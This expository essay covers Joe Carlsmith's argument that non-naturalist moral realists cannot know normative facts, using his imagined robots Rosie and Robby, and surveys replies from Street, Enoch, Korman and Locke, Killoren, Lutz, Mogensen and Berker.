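# Carlsmith's "The ignorance of normative realism bot" and the problem of knowing non-natural normative facts

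## What is non-naturalist realism, and why is it hard to see how we could know its facts?

Metaethics is the study of what claims about good, bad, right and wrong are about, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could find out. Realists in metaethics hold that some of these claims are true and that their truth doesn't depend on what anybody values. Non-naturalist realists add that the facts that make them true lie outside the natural world. On their view, the badness of pain is a further fact beyond any facts about nerves or how much people dislike being hurt, and it has no effect on anything, including our brains. Almost everyone, including these realists, believes that pain is bad. But if the badness of pain has never influenced anyone's mind, it is hard to see how anyone could have come to know about it.

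In the 2022 essay "The ignorance of normative realism bot", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if non-naturalist realism is true, nobody could know the normative facts. He imagines two robots, Rosie and Robby, whose goals depend on an envelope they cannot read. He uses them to make a point about people, chiefly those who hold this kind of realism, and admits that he once badly wanted the view to be true. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude.

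### What the realist is committed to

A normative fact is a fact about what is good, bad, right or wrong, or about what someone has reason to do or believe. In an earlier essay, "The despair of normative realism bot", Carlsmith breaks non-naturalist realism into three commitments. The first, cognitivism, is that normative judgments can be true or false. The second, judgment non-naturalism, is that these judgments could be true only if there were normative facts over and above the facts about the natural world. The third, metaphysical non-naturalism, is that such facts exist.

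Someone who accepts the first two and rejects the last is a nihilist, or error theorist. For her, asking whether there is more reason to do one thing than another is like asking which of two fires gives off more phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Carlsmith regards realism and nihilism as closely related views, since realists and nihilists agree about what it would take for pain to be bad but disagree about whether those conditions are met.

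"Natural" is hard to define. Carlsmith uses it to mean roughly whatever one would expect to find in the best scientific picture of the world, at every level from particles to economies. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, says natural properties could be either those that figure in the natural sciences, plus whatever reduces to them, or descriptive properties in general. Which definition we use makes little difference to the problem of knowledge.

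For the realist, the fundamental moral facts must also be independent of us, holding whatever anyone thinks or feels. These facts combine with circumstances to settle the other moral facts, some of which plainly depend on people's attitudes. Schechter points out that if a host's friends detest strawberry ice cream, that is part of why it would be better to bring vanilla.

Anti-realism is any view on which there are no normative facts independent of what people value or would value. Such a view can still allow that people make normative mistakes. On one version, constructivism, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her intuitions and general principles until they fit together. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is then mistaken by the standard of his own values if he would give up that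 judgment in reflective equilibrium.

Non-naturalist realists accept that the normative supervenes on the natural, which means that two situations can differ normatively only if they also differ in some natural respect. Suppose two people have the same burn, the same sensations and the same history, in surroundings that are alike down to the last atom. If one person's pain is bad, so is the other's.

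On the standard non-naturalist picture, normative facts cause nothing in the natural world, including our beliefs. This thesis is called causal inertness. Suppose a woman puts her hand on a hot stove. The heat damages her skin, her nerves fire, she feels pain, and she snatches her hand back and thinks "that was bad". A scientist could explain this in terms of her cells, her psychology, or the culture in which she learned the word "bad". If the non-naturalist picture is right, the badness itself would play no causal role in any of these explanations.

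Most non-naturalists themselves accept that moral facts don't cause moral beliefs, as Werner (2016) notes in *Seeing Right from Wrong*. Schechter derives this thesis from the plausible assumption that natural events have no non-natural causes. The thesis does conflict with ordinary speech, since people say that the wrongness of slavery helped to end it. Schechter expects the non-naturalist to treat such remarks as shorthand for the claim that the suffering slavery caused helped to end it, and that the wrongness merely accompanied the suffering.

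Realists disagree about how much metaphysics their view requires. David Enoch, whose 2011 defence of the view Carlsmith mostly has in mind, holds that the reasons people have to prevent pain are an additional feature of the world. Alien scientists whose theories left those reasons out would, on his view, be missing part of objective reality, however good their physics. Derek Parfit, also writing in 2011, held by contrast that there are irreducibly normative truths which are true in the strongest sense but have no ontological implications, so nothing extra has to exist, in space and time or anywhere else, for them to be true.

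Carlsmith finds Parfit's position obscure and suspects that it isn't stable, though he concedes that he has never settled the matter. The difference between Parfit's view and Enoch's does little to solve the problem of knowledge, because a truth that requires nothing extra to exist can no more influence what anybody believes than one of Enoch's metaphysically heavier facts can. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for both views.

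Werner traces this difficulty to a 1973 paper on the philosophy of mathematics by Paul Benacerraf, who argued that knowledge requires a causal relation to the thing known, that nobody has such a relation to abstract objects, and that mathematics therefore cannot be about abstract objects. Replacing abstract objects with non-natural properties turns this into an argument against moral realism. The argument fails as it stands, because people can know facts that did not cause their beliefs. In Schechter's example, a cook who looks at a pot on the stove can know that the water will boil, although it has not boiled yet.

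So we can't conclude that normative facts are unknowable just because they cause nothing. Werner replaces the causal requirement with a weaker one, that a theory of knowledge for any subject should explain how justified beliefs about it could be in some way responsive to the facts. The realist needs what is called epistemic access, a connection to a set of facts that makes one's beliefs about them true by more than luck.

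### The robot and the envelope

Carlsmith introduced his robot in the earlier essay, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The robot's value system assumes that a sealed platinum chest somewhere inside Mount Everest holds an envelope containing an algorithm for ranking the worlds the robot could bring about. The robot's only aim is to do as well as possible by that ranking. It searches through the actions open to it, predicts where each would lead, rates the results by its best guess at the algorithm, and acts accordingly. It also has something like desires and intuitions, which it treats as evidence about the algorithm.

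The algorithm stands for the normative facts. The robot's devotion to it stands for judgment non-naturalism. Joy or friendship counts for the robot only if the envelope ranks it highly, just as joy counts for this kind of realist only if it also has the non-natural property of being good. The robot's desires and intuitions stand for our evaluative attitudes, which are the desires, intuitions and experiences of things as good or bad from which value judgments start. The mountain stands for the distance between us and the facts, but only loosely, because a robot with a good enough drill could in principle reach the chest, while no drill could reach a non-natural fact. In the later essay, Carlsmith moves the envelope further away.

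Most of the earlier essay concerns a robot that learns the envelope probably doesn't exist. The robot keeps asking what would be written in the envelope instead of following its desires. It may end up acting only for the sake of the unlikely worlds that contain an envelope, because in the others no action ranks above any other. Carlsmith has met philosophers who handle nihilism in much this way. He doubts that all humans work like that. He would free a trapped deer, for example, whether or not there were non-natural facts.

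The later essay grew out of a different discovery, which the earlier one mentions only in passing. The robot learns that the process that produced its desires and intuitions had no causal or explanatory connection to what is written in the envelope. Philosophers call such information a defeater, because it removes a belief's justification. A woman who reads noon off a station clock loses her reason to think it is noon when a porter tells her the clock stopped last week, though it may still be noon. The robot's intuitions may likewise be right, but it no longer has any grounds for thinking so, and it has no other evidence.

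### Street's Darwinian dilemma

For human beings, the best-known candidate for the corresponding discovery is evolution. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Hardly anyone thinks that a person's kindness is a reason to harm that person. Creatures inclined to favor their children and return favors left more descendants than creatures inclined to repay kindness with harm would have. Chimpanzees seem to have a similar inclination to help those who have groomed or fed them.

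Street thinks evolution influenced our moral judgments indirectly. Humans inherited unreflective tendencies towards some responses and away from others, rather than moral principles, and these tendencies then shaped the judgments they made once they could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, their considered moral judgments would be different too. She presents her argument as conditional on this evolutionary story being roughly right.

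The realist now has to say how natural selection relates to the independent truth about value. If there is no relation, selection has pushed human values about as wind and tides push a boat whose crew wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by chance. Because the number of possible value systems is huge, most of our value judgments would then probably be false, which few realists could accept.

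A realist may answer that people can correct their values through reflection, since they have reflected on them for thousands of years and rejected some. Street agrees that reflection has changed a great deal, but she denies that it gives people an independent guide to the truth. To examine one value judgment, a person has to rely on others, which have the same origins. Reflective equilibrium makes a set of judgments coherent, but if nearly all of them started out unrelated to the truth, coherence brings them no closer to it.

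Suppose instead that there is a relation, and that selection favoured our ancestors because they could grasp truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and points out that it is a scientific hypothesis with rivals. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which value judgments spread because they prompted useful responses to circumstances, somewhat as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the judgment was true.

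She thinks the adaptive link account easily beats the tracking account. It doesn't need the extra truths, and it is clearer about the mechanism. It is easy to see why selection favoured noticing fires, since an animal that fails to notice one gets burned, but an irreducibly normative truth can't physically harm anyone who misses it. The adaptive link account also explains more of what people actually value. Humans have a deep tendency to favour their own group, which many now reject as unjustified. The adaptive link account readily explains that tendency, while the tracking account cannot attribute it to a perception of the truth.

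Street mentions in a note that this second option raises a further problem for the non-naturalist. If truths about value helped to determine which of our ancestors survived, they affected the natural world, so they are not causally inert. Street holds that tracking is the only relation a realist can assert. This claim is more open to dispute than the rest of the argument, and Enoch later proposed a different link between evolution and value.

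Pain looks like the realist's best case, and Street discusses it at length. If disliking a sensation is not part of what makes it pain, then a drug could make a patient enjoy the pain of his broken leg. It seems wrong to insist that the sensation would still give him a reason to stop it. If the realist insists anyway, evolution explains why most people recoil from such sensations, whether or not the sensations are bad. If disliking is part of pain, then pain is bad at least partly because of the sufferer's own attitude, which the realist set out to deny.

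This last step doesn't follow, because a realist can say the fundamental truth is the general principle that people have a reason to avoid sensations they dislike, and that this principle holds whatever anyone thinks of it. A person's dislike of a sensation then plays the same role as the friends' dislike of strawberry. But the realist still has to explain how we know the principle.

The anti-realist doesn't have this problem. Broken bones are bad, and evolution led people to think so. For Street, this is no coincidence, because what is valuable depends on how well people's attitudes hold up when judged against one another. Natural selection, along with many other causes, gave people the attitudes they started with, and she can leave that history entirely to scientists.

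### Why evolution is inessential

Street writes that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian, but much larger". Any influence on our values would raise the same dilemma, provided that it is extensive enough to threaten scepticism and that the best account of it doesn't mention independent normative truths. Carlsmith doesn't centre the argument on evolution. He says one could run it on the cultural origins of a person's beliefs. Suppose she believes that cruelty is wrong because her grandmother taught her so, and the grandmother learned it from a preacher, who learned it from a book. If normative facts are causally inert, then however far back we trace the chain, we won't reach a person whose belief such a fact helped to produce.

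Schechter reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A satisfying explanation of how people come to have mostly true moral beliefs would answer the evolutionary challenge. Without one, non-naturalist realists have a problem regardless of evolution, because on their view our moral beliefs neither determine the moral facts nor are caused by them. Schechter thinks evolution makes this problem more vivid, but that this effect is more psychological than epistemological. He allows that evolution may matter more against naturalist realists, who think moral facts are natural facts and so can say that those facts caused our beliefs. The details of what selection favoured could count as evidence against them. Non-naturalists have already ruled out that causal explanation, whatever biologists or historians discover about the origins of our values.

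## What do the robots Rosie and Robby show?

Rosie is an envelope robot, like the one in Carlsmith's earlier essay. She wakes up in a computer simulation, where an avatar of its creator, Eccentric Ed, explains her situation. The envelope with her scoring rule is on Ed's desk, outside the simulation. Nobody has opened it or knows what process determined its contents. Ed chose Rosie's evaluative attitudes by phoning Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel oddly associates apple pie with helium, so Rosie has a somewhat incoherent set of desires and intuitions that favour filling the simulation with helium. After she has lived for about a hundred simulated years, Ed will take her out of the simulation, open the envelope and tell her how much she improved the world by the envelope's standard.

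Carlsmith thinks Rosie has no idea what is in the envelope. Helium seems good to her, but it would seem just as good if the envelope favoured oxygen, because Merkel's associations have nothing to do with the contents. Rosie may have had some right to trust her intuitions before she met Ed, but if so, what he tells her is a defeater.

Thinking harder won't help her much. If she works towards reflective equilibrium, her love of helium will become more coherent. If she sets her attitudes aside and relies on logic, she may be able to reject scoring rules that contradict themselves, but rules that favour helium, oxygen or paperclips can all be consistent. She could also guess at how the contents came to be there, which Carlsmith thinks would be better than trusting her intuitions but still wouldn't help much.

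### Attempts to rescue Rosie

Rosie might reply that she considers a helium rule very likely from the start, whatever Ed says about her intuitions. This would clearly be a mistake if she knew someone had drawn the rule from a hat containing a trillion rules, only one of which favoured helium. Her defender might say that the hat fixes her starting probability, or prior, but that without one she can choose her own.

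Carlsmith responds by comparing the case to guessing the billionth digit of pi. No lottery determines that digit, but Rosie still shouldn't be confident that it is 9 just because 9 reminds Merkel of apple pie. The comparison is imperfect because there is an obvious prior for each of the ten possible digits, 10%, but not for each possible scoring rule. Carlsmith accepts this but denies that it makes every prior reasonable. He also suspects that Rosie's confidence comes from the same intuitions that Ed has discredited.

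Even if the envelope's contents could not have been different, that would not make Merkel's associations a guide to them. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different either, and Merkel's associations are no guide to it. This version of the case matters for realists because they usually think that fundamental normative truths could not have been different.

Perhaps Rosie's attitudes could not easily have been different. Merkel may have been bound to think of helium, or the simulation may work only if its inhabitants love helium. Carlsmith says this would just make Rosie "more robustly screwed", since she would hold the same unfounded view in every similar situation.

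If both variations hold and the envelope favours helium, Rosie is right and could not easily have been wrong. Carlsmith still thinks she is lucky in a deeper sense, because nothing about the envelope explains why she loves helium, and nothing else explains both her love and the envelope's contents. So she shouldn't expect her attitudes to be accurate, even if they are.

### The witch

Rosie's attitudes could be good evidence of what is in the envelope if a witch had linked the two. Suppose the witch throws a dart at the periodic table, puts a note in the envelope that reads "maximize" followed by the name of the element the dart hits, and makes Merkel associate that element with apple pie. If Rosie knows this, her love of helium is strong evidence that the note reads "maximize helium". The note still has no influence on her, but the dart throw explains both its contents and her attitudes.

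To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Rosie knows that the envelope favours exactly one of the 118 known elements, each equally likely. If Merkel's associations are unrelated to the envelope, Rosie's love of helium leaves the probability of helium at 1/118, or about 0.85%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the witch acted. If she did, the envelope certainly favours helium, and if she didn't, the probability is still 1/118. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/118, or about 50.4%.

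This calculation assumes that, without the witch, Merkel was equally likely to think of any element. If she was certain to think of helium unless the witch interfered, Rosie's love of helium would be evidence that the witch had not acted. The probability that the envelope favours helium would then be 2/119, or about 1.7%.

The assumption of 118 equally likely rules is more contentious. A scoring rule could favour pleasure, paperclips or countless other things, and nobody can divide probability equally over an infinite list. People also disagree about how to group the possibilities. Someone who treats "helium" and "anything else" as two equally likely options gives helium a prior of 50%. But these disputes are only about Rosie's prior. Whatever it is, her attitudes give her no reason to change it if they are unrelated to the envelope.

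### From Rosie to the realist

Carlsmith thinks that non-naturalist realism puts people in Rosie's position. He doesn't give the argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Once Rosie learns that nothing connects the origin of her attitudes with the contents of the envelope, and that she has nothing else to go on, she has no good reason to trust her views about those contents.
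2. If non-naturalist realism is true, the fundamental normative facts have no influence on the natural world, and neither natural events nor a creator determine what they are.
3. Natural processes produced our evaluative attitudes.
4. So, if non-naturalist realism is true, nothing connects the origin of our evaluative attitudes with the fundamental normative facts.
5. We have nothing else to go on.
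6. Whatever makes Rosie's position hopeless would then make ours hopeless too.
7. So, if non-naturalist realism is true and we understand what it implies, we have no good reason to trust our views about the normative facts.

The second premise is stronger than causal inertness because it includes explanatory inertness, the claim that normative facts do not explain anything in the natural world, causally or otherwise. Some realists would reject explanatory inertness. The premise also rules out a witch, because on the standard realist view no event made pleasure, rather than helium, good, and no god decided what would be good and then created people to love it.

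Someone might challenge the fifth premise by proposing that we ask aliens, or create new kinds of minds and compare their values. Carlsmith replies that these creatures would also be part of the natural world and would have no more contact with the normative facts than we do.

Carlsmith admits that the sixth premise depends on a likeness between the two cases. He offers no theory of knowledge or justification and has no settled view about exactly what Rosie lacks. Instead, he asks readers to compare Rosie with the realist and judge whether their positions are bad for the same reason. This is a legitimate way to argue, since people could see that a stopped clock was a poor guide to the time long before anyone had a good definition of knowledge. But a realist who finds a relevant difference between herself and Rosie can agree that Rosie is ignorant without accepting the same about herself.

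### Robby and the existence of normative facts

Rosie at least has evidence that her envelope exists, because Ed has been in contact with it and told her about it. Carlsmith's other robot, Robby, has none. His envelope is supposed to be in a parallel world that nobody can ever reach, and nobody can verify that it exists. Ed tells Robby that he asked Merkel what sort of robot value system reminded her of strawberry jam, and that she described one that presupposes an envelope of this kind. Ed then used her apple-pie associations to give Robby a love of helium. So the origin of Robby's belief in the envelope is unconnected to whether the envelope exists.

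Carlsmith thinks the realist is like Robby. She may be convinced that there must be normative facts because deliberation would make no sense without them. But if such facts influence nothing, she would be just as convinced if there were none. Carlsmith concedes that it is harder to show that an inaccessible realm is unlikely to exist than that an envelope is unlikely to favour helium, but he finds both conclusions plausible.

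Carlsmith also has a more personal reason for doubt. When he imagines himself as a realist, he is persuaded because particular things, such as love and joy, seem objectively good. He is much less drawn to the abstract idea that something must be objectively good, even if it turns out to be torture or eating bricks. If Rosie's case undermines his confidence in the particular examples, it also weakens his reason to believe in normative facts in general. He warns that this argument is hard to make rigorous and may not work. It also has little force against realists who find the abstract idea convincing on its own.

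### Is Rosie's problem that she could easily have been wrong?

One diagnosis depends on what Rosie would have believed in other possible situations. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief on the same question using the same method. It is sensitive if, had it been false, she would not have held it. In *Modal Security* (2020), Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the principle that information can undermine beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive.

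The original Rosie case fits this principle, because Merkel could presumably have associated apple pie with something else. A harder case is the variation in which neither the envelope nor Rosie's attitudes could easily have been different. If Rosie can rely on her belief that the envelope favours helium, she can work out that the belief is safe.

Carlsmith adapted the simulation that needs helium lovers from a paper he cites as "Zorman and Locke (2020)", almost certainly a slip for Korman and Locke's *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020), which describes a very similar case. Neora lives in a simulation whose designers could produce conscious minds only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in an all-powerful deity. She learns this and accepts that the deity, if it exists, had nothing to do with her belief. She could still reason that such a being could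 not easily have failed to exist, and that she could not easily have failed to believe in it. She could then consider her belief safe, but Korman and Locke think she would be irrational to keep it.

Sensitivity doesn't solve the problem either. Lois has a powerful intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and then learns that a hypnotist flipped a coin to decide whether to give her that intuition or the opposite one. If the conjecture is true, it could not have been false. On one theory of conditionals, this makes it trivially true that Lois would not have believed the conjecture had it been false. Someone who reasonably accepts that theory could argue that Lois's belief is sensitive, but Lois should still give it up.

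Clarke-Doane asks how information could require people to give up a belief without giving them reason to doubt that the belief was almost bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that the information does give them reason to doubt this. Neora's only reason to think her belief bound to be true is the belief itself, and she has lost her grounds for holding it.

A defender of the modal view could instead describe Rosie's method more broadly, as going by Merkel's associations. That method could easily lead her astray on other questions, even if it always gives her the same answer about the envelope. But there is no agreed way to decide how broadly to describe a method. Korman and Locke (2021) say in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* that Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge this difficulty.

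### Korman and Locke's constraint and the occasionalist reply

In their 2020 paper, Korman and Locke argue that Neora's belief loses its justification simply because she knows that it has no explanatory connection with the facts. A crude rule would require people to suspend any belief that neither explains nor is explained by the particular fact it is about. This rule would be too strict, as Benacerraf's causal requirement is. Someone who sees a fire in the fireplace would not be allowed to believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney.

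Korman and Locke's refined constraint applies to a whole domain of facts. It requires a person to suspend a belief about a domain if she thinks that the belief neither explains nor is explained by any facts in that domain. The constraint allows the belief about the smoke, because past observations of smoke and chimneys help to explain that belief. But a realist who thinks that moral facts and moral beliefs never explain one another has to suspend her moral beliefs. Korman and Locke conclude that realists need an account on which moral facts explain moral beliefs, not that realism is false.

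Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, objects that a belief can belong to many domains. The belief that the sun will burn out in five billion years is about physics and also about the distant future, and no fact about the distant future explains why scientists hold it. If being cut off from one domain were enough to undermine a belief, scientists would have to give this one up. If a belief is undermined only when it is cut off from all its domains, Killoren thinks the realist can avoid giving up normative beliefs.

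Killoren proposes a view called moral occasionalism, on which the same natural facts make moral claims true and cause people to believe them. Suppose an observer sees a hoodlum set fire to a cat. The cat's pain makes the act wrong and also leads the observer to believe that it is wrong, but the wrongness doesn't explain the belief. Killoren puts moral facts and the natural facts that ground them in one domain, the subject matter of ethics, so the observer's belief is connected to that domain. This account is a third-factor explanation, which explains why beliefs match facts by appealing to something linked to both, though neither explains the other.

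Killoren has found a weakness in the constraint, but his reply doesn't solve Rosie's problem. Suppose Rosie sees a tank of helium and concludes that her world is better for it. If the envelope favours helium, the tank explains both her belief and why it is true. But she still has no reason to think that the envelope favours helium. In the same way, the observer can't learn from the cat's pain whether causing pain is wrong. The witch can help Rosie because the witch's dart throw determines the scoring rule itself, whereas nothing in the natural world determines the realist's fundamental principles. Killoren says that he has given no positive reason to accept moral occasionalism, and that belief in it may be vulnerable to a similar argument.

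In 2021, Korman and Locke gave up the version based on domains, citing Killoren's paper. Their new principle concerns the facts that a person treats as reasons for a belief. The belief loses its justification if she isn't entitled to think that those facts support it, given everything else she ought to accept. In one of their examples, a woman reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that the author knew nothing about the country and made it up. What she read no longer supports her belief. The principle also gives the right result for Rosie, because what Ed told her means that her attraction to helium doesn't support any view about the envelope.

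Barker, in *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, objects that this principle can't fully explain why a belief loses its justification. To apply it, we need to know what else the person ought to accept, including whether she has a defeater, but whether she has one is what we are supposed to learn by applying the principle. Barker suggests asking instead whether she thinks the belief is explanatorily connected to the facts that make it true. Rosie's belief fails this test as well. The result for fundamental moral beliefs is less clear, because some philosophers think that truths that could not have been otherwise don't need facts to make them true.

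### Lutz's "because" condition

The constraints from Korman and Locke and from Barker are about when a person should give up a belief, while Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, proposes a condition on knowledge. Under this condition, to know something without inferring it from other beliefs, a person must base her belief on an experience, intuition or similar mental state that has a direct explanatory connection with the fact. When someone sees a cat on a mat, for example, the cat causes the visual experience that leads her to believe it is there. Lutz calls the condition "becausal" because the explanation doesn't have to be causal.

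To show why knowledge needs such a connection, Lutz describes Connie. A stage hypnotist has conditioned her so that whenever she hears a bell, she believes that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked this claim at random and thinks it is false. The bell can produce only this belief, which is necessarily true, so Lutz counts it as safe and sensitive. But Connie is right only by accident, because the claim's truth doesn't explain why she believes it.

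The connection has to be direct because common causes are too easy to find. The Big Bang, for example, helps to explain every belief and every fact. Lutz's condition allows for knowledge of the future, because people infer it from what they know about the past and present. The condition also fits the witch case, since Rosie can infer what the envelope favours from her love of helium and what she knows about the witch. If she had never heard of the witch, her belief would still be true, but it wouldn't be knowledge.

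The condition also allows for knowledge that comes from understanding concepts. Concepts partly make up our thoughts, so the relations between them can help explain our mental states without causing them. Lutz doubts that this explains moral knowledge. Someone who thinks killing is good may be morally confused, but he doesn't seem to misunderstand a concept the way someone who talks about married bachelors does.

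Lutz defines non-natural facts as facts that cannot explain our observations, so by this definition nobody can know them without inference. A realist who thinks normative facts explain some of our beliefs would reject the definition. Lutz has not ruled out inferred moral knowledge, but people would have to infer it from non-moral premises, and he thinks Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a serious obstacle to that.

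Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, go further and treat the "because" condition as an account of knowledge in general. Mortini argues that their account fails, and *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) presents two counterexamples in which people know things by deduction without meeting the condition. These counterexamples may require changes to the general account, but they do little to show that Rosie knows what is in the envelope, because she has no premises from which to deduce it.

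## Can realists explain the match, or show that the doubt applies to everything?

Realists who accept that normative facts are causally inert usually answer arguments like Carlsmith's in one of two ways. Some try to explain why our values roughly match those facts even though neither influences the other. Others argue that the doubt, if sound, would apply to perception, logic and mathematics as much as to ethics.

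### Enoch's third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the realist's hardest task is to explain why people's normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. The realist denies that either produces the other, so Enoch looks for a third factor linked to both.

Enoch begins by assuming that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favoured creatures whose values helped them survive and reproduce, so it pushed our ancestors towards valuing survival and whatever promotes it, such as food, safety and healthy children. If the assumption is right, these things are at least somewhat good, so selection pushed our ancestors roughly towards the normative truth, even though that truth had no influence on selection. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony.

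This explanation works even if survival is good only because it makes other good things possible. Enoch also thinks there isn't much of a correlation to explain, since realists agree that people make many moral mistakes. If people began with a rough tendency towards the truth, they could improve their views through reflection, by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

Other realists choose different third factors. David Copp (2008) assumes that the true norms are those that help societies meet their needs. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Evolution made our ancestors enjoy what helped them reproduce, so it both gave them things that were good for them and led them to value those things. An advantage of this version is that if humans had evolved to enjoy different things, those things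 would mostly have been good for them instead. Skarsaune accepts that if pleasure is not usually good, many or most of our value judgments are probably false, but he thinks anyone should accept this.

### Has the coincidence only moved?

To Carlsmith, this sounds like Rosie telling Ed not to worry, because whatever Merkel associates with apple pie happens to be what the envelope favours. If true, that would explain why her attitudes were accurate, but she has no reason to believe it.

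Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, puts the objection in general terms. Suppose that certain norms helped groups to survive because they promoted peaceful cooperation, and that promoting peaceful cooperation is also what makes norms correct. Why should the same feature do both? The realist can call this a coincidence or look for another factor to explain it, but the same question arises about that factor, so either way she has only moved the coincidence.

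Bhogal (2023), in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, illustrates that a common explanation doesn't always remove a coincidence. A boy throws two balls, which collide in mid-air and fly off onto separate balconies. Each hits a piano and strikes the high A. The collision explains both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they are the same. Bhogal gives a similar example from cosmology. The cosmic microwave background, radiation that fills the universe, has almost the same temperature everywhere, about 2.725 kelvin. On some versions of the Big Bang theory, parts of the universe were always too far apart to have exchanged heat. The early state of the universe would still explain the temperature in each part, but cosmologists saw the unexplained match as a powerful reason to reject those versions.

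In his 2011 book, Enoch concedes that "a miracle remains" and that this makes his realism somewhat less plausible. He considers the loss of plausibility acceptable because he has replaced many coincidences, between our various beliefs and the facts, with a single one between the aim of evolution and the good. Carlsmith replies that Rosie also needs only one coincidence, between Merkel's associations and the envelope, and that this is enough to undermine her position. Natural selection also can't play the witch's role, because it doesn't determine what is good.

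Carlsmith also doubts that a roughly right start would get us to the truth. If the answer in the envelope is oxygen, Rosie's love of helium is remarkably close, given everything else the answer could have been. But reflection will only make her more consistent about helium. People who start out valuing survival face the same problem. They might conclude that everyone's survival matters equally, or that their own family's matters more. Either conclusion can be part of a coherent view, and if normative facts have no influence on reflection, they can't lead anyone to the right one.

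Mogensen's objection to third factors helps Carlsmith, but Mogensen doesn't think the remaining coincidence refutes realism. All explanations end somewhere, and some coincidences are harmless. The 13th digits of the constants pi and e are both 9, for example, but nobody doubts mathematics for that reason. A coincidence counts against a theory when the theory makes it very improbable and a credible rival makes it much more likely. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row, we should suspect it is biased. Mogensen grants that realism and evolution together give us no reason to expect our moral beliefs to be true. But he denies that they give us reason to expect the beliefs to be false, and he calls the problem "illusory".

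Carlsmith can accept most of this, since he only needs to show that our attitudes are no evidence about the normative facts, not that they are probably wrong. He and Mogensen disagree about default trust. Mogensen assumes that people are entitled to rely on their moral beliefs until they get a reason not to, and Carlsmith thinks realists already have such a reason.

### Can moral beliefs vouch for themselves?

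Enoch's assumption that survival is good is a moral belief, so he seems to be relying on the beliefs he has to defend. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, discusses Andrew Moon's argument that this can be legitimate. Moon considers a pill that ruins the thinking of 95% of the people who take it. Before a man takes it, a scientist he knows to be trustworthy tells him that he is among the immune 5%. According to Moon, the man never acquires a reason to doubt his own mind, although he has to use it to remember what the scientist said.

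Moon doesn't know whether moral realists are in a similar position. Klenk argues that they aren't, and he also doubts the pill case, because someone who wasn't immune might seem to remember the same conversation just as vividly. Even if Moon is right about the pill, the realist has no counterpart to the scientist, because her belief that survival is good comes from the attitudes whose reliability is in question.

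Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, replies that everyone has this problem. People can't show that perception is reliable without using their senses. If they defend induction by pointing out that it has worked so far, they are using induction, because they are inferring what will happen from what has happened before. They also have to use logic to argue that logic is reliable. Berker suspects that this problem may have no satisfactory solution, but he thinks it is no worse for ethics than for any other subject.

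Street thinks perception is in a better position. She compares two ways of defending it. Someone could say that there is a table in front of them, that evolution gave them the capacity to judge so, and that the capacity must therefore be reliable. Or they could explain that animals run into objects, eat them and get eaten by them, so those that detected objects accurately left more descendants. Both defences rely on perception, but Street thinks only the second gives us a reason to trust it. She thinks third-factor explanations resemble the first.

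Berker says that third-factor explanations are more like the second defence, since they also combine several claims into an account of why a faculty is reliable. He also thinks the second defence is no better than the first. Suppose someone finds a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. The book includes a story about how people checked books of this kind for accuracy and destroyed the unreliable ones. Berker thinks this story gives the reader no reason to trust the book.

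Carlsmith says this example gives him pause. He replies that perception doesn't need extra support, because people were justified in trusting their eyes long before they knew how eyes work, and the scientific account of perception gives us no reason to stop. He then imagines a second book, which says it is completely accurate but is one of thousands produced by a king's monkey jumping on a collection of pens. If an oracle told him exactly one of the two books was accurate, he would bet on Berker's.

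He thinks Rosie's story about herself is like the monkey's book, but that her position is worse because she can believe Ed without relying on her attitudes about the envelope. A reader learns about the monkey only from the book, and so has to believe part of it to distrust the rest.

Carlsmith also thinks that trusting our senses lets us learn much more about them, such as how an ear detects sound and why animals that hear well tend to survive. But if Rosie assumes that the envelope favours helium, she learns nothing about how she could have known this.

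### How much luck is too much?

A realist may answer that all knowledge involves luck. Someone who knows the earth is round is lucky that her parents didn't teach her it is flat. Carlsmith thinks the amount of luck depends partly on how likely error was. If he knew that someone had placed him at random in one of a trillion simulations, all but one of which produce wildly false perceptual beliefs, he would bet that his perceptual beliefs were false, however convincing everything looked.

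We don't know of any such lottery for our own senses, so we have to decide how likely deception is to begin with. The most principled answer Carlsmith knows of is the Universal Distribution, a way of assigning probabilities that favours worlds with simpler descriptions. The laws and starting conditions of an old universe probably have a shorter description than a universe that began five minutes ago with all its fossils and memories in place. He admits this answer is far from obviously right. Rosie can't appeal to priors in the same way, since she would have to set them before consulting her intuitions.

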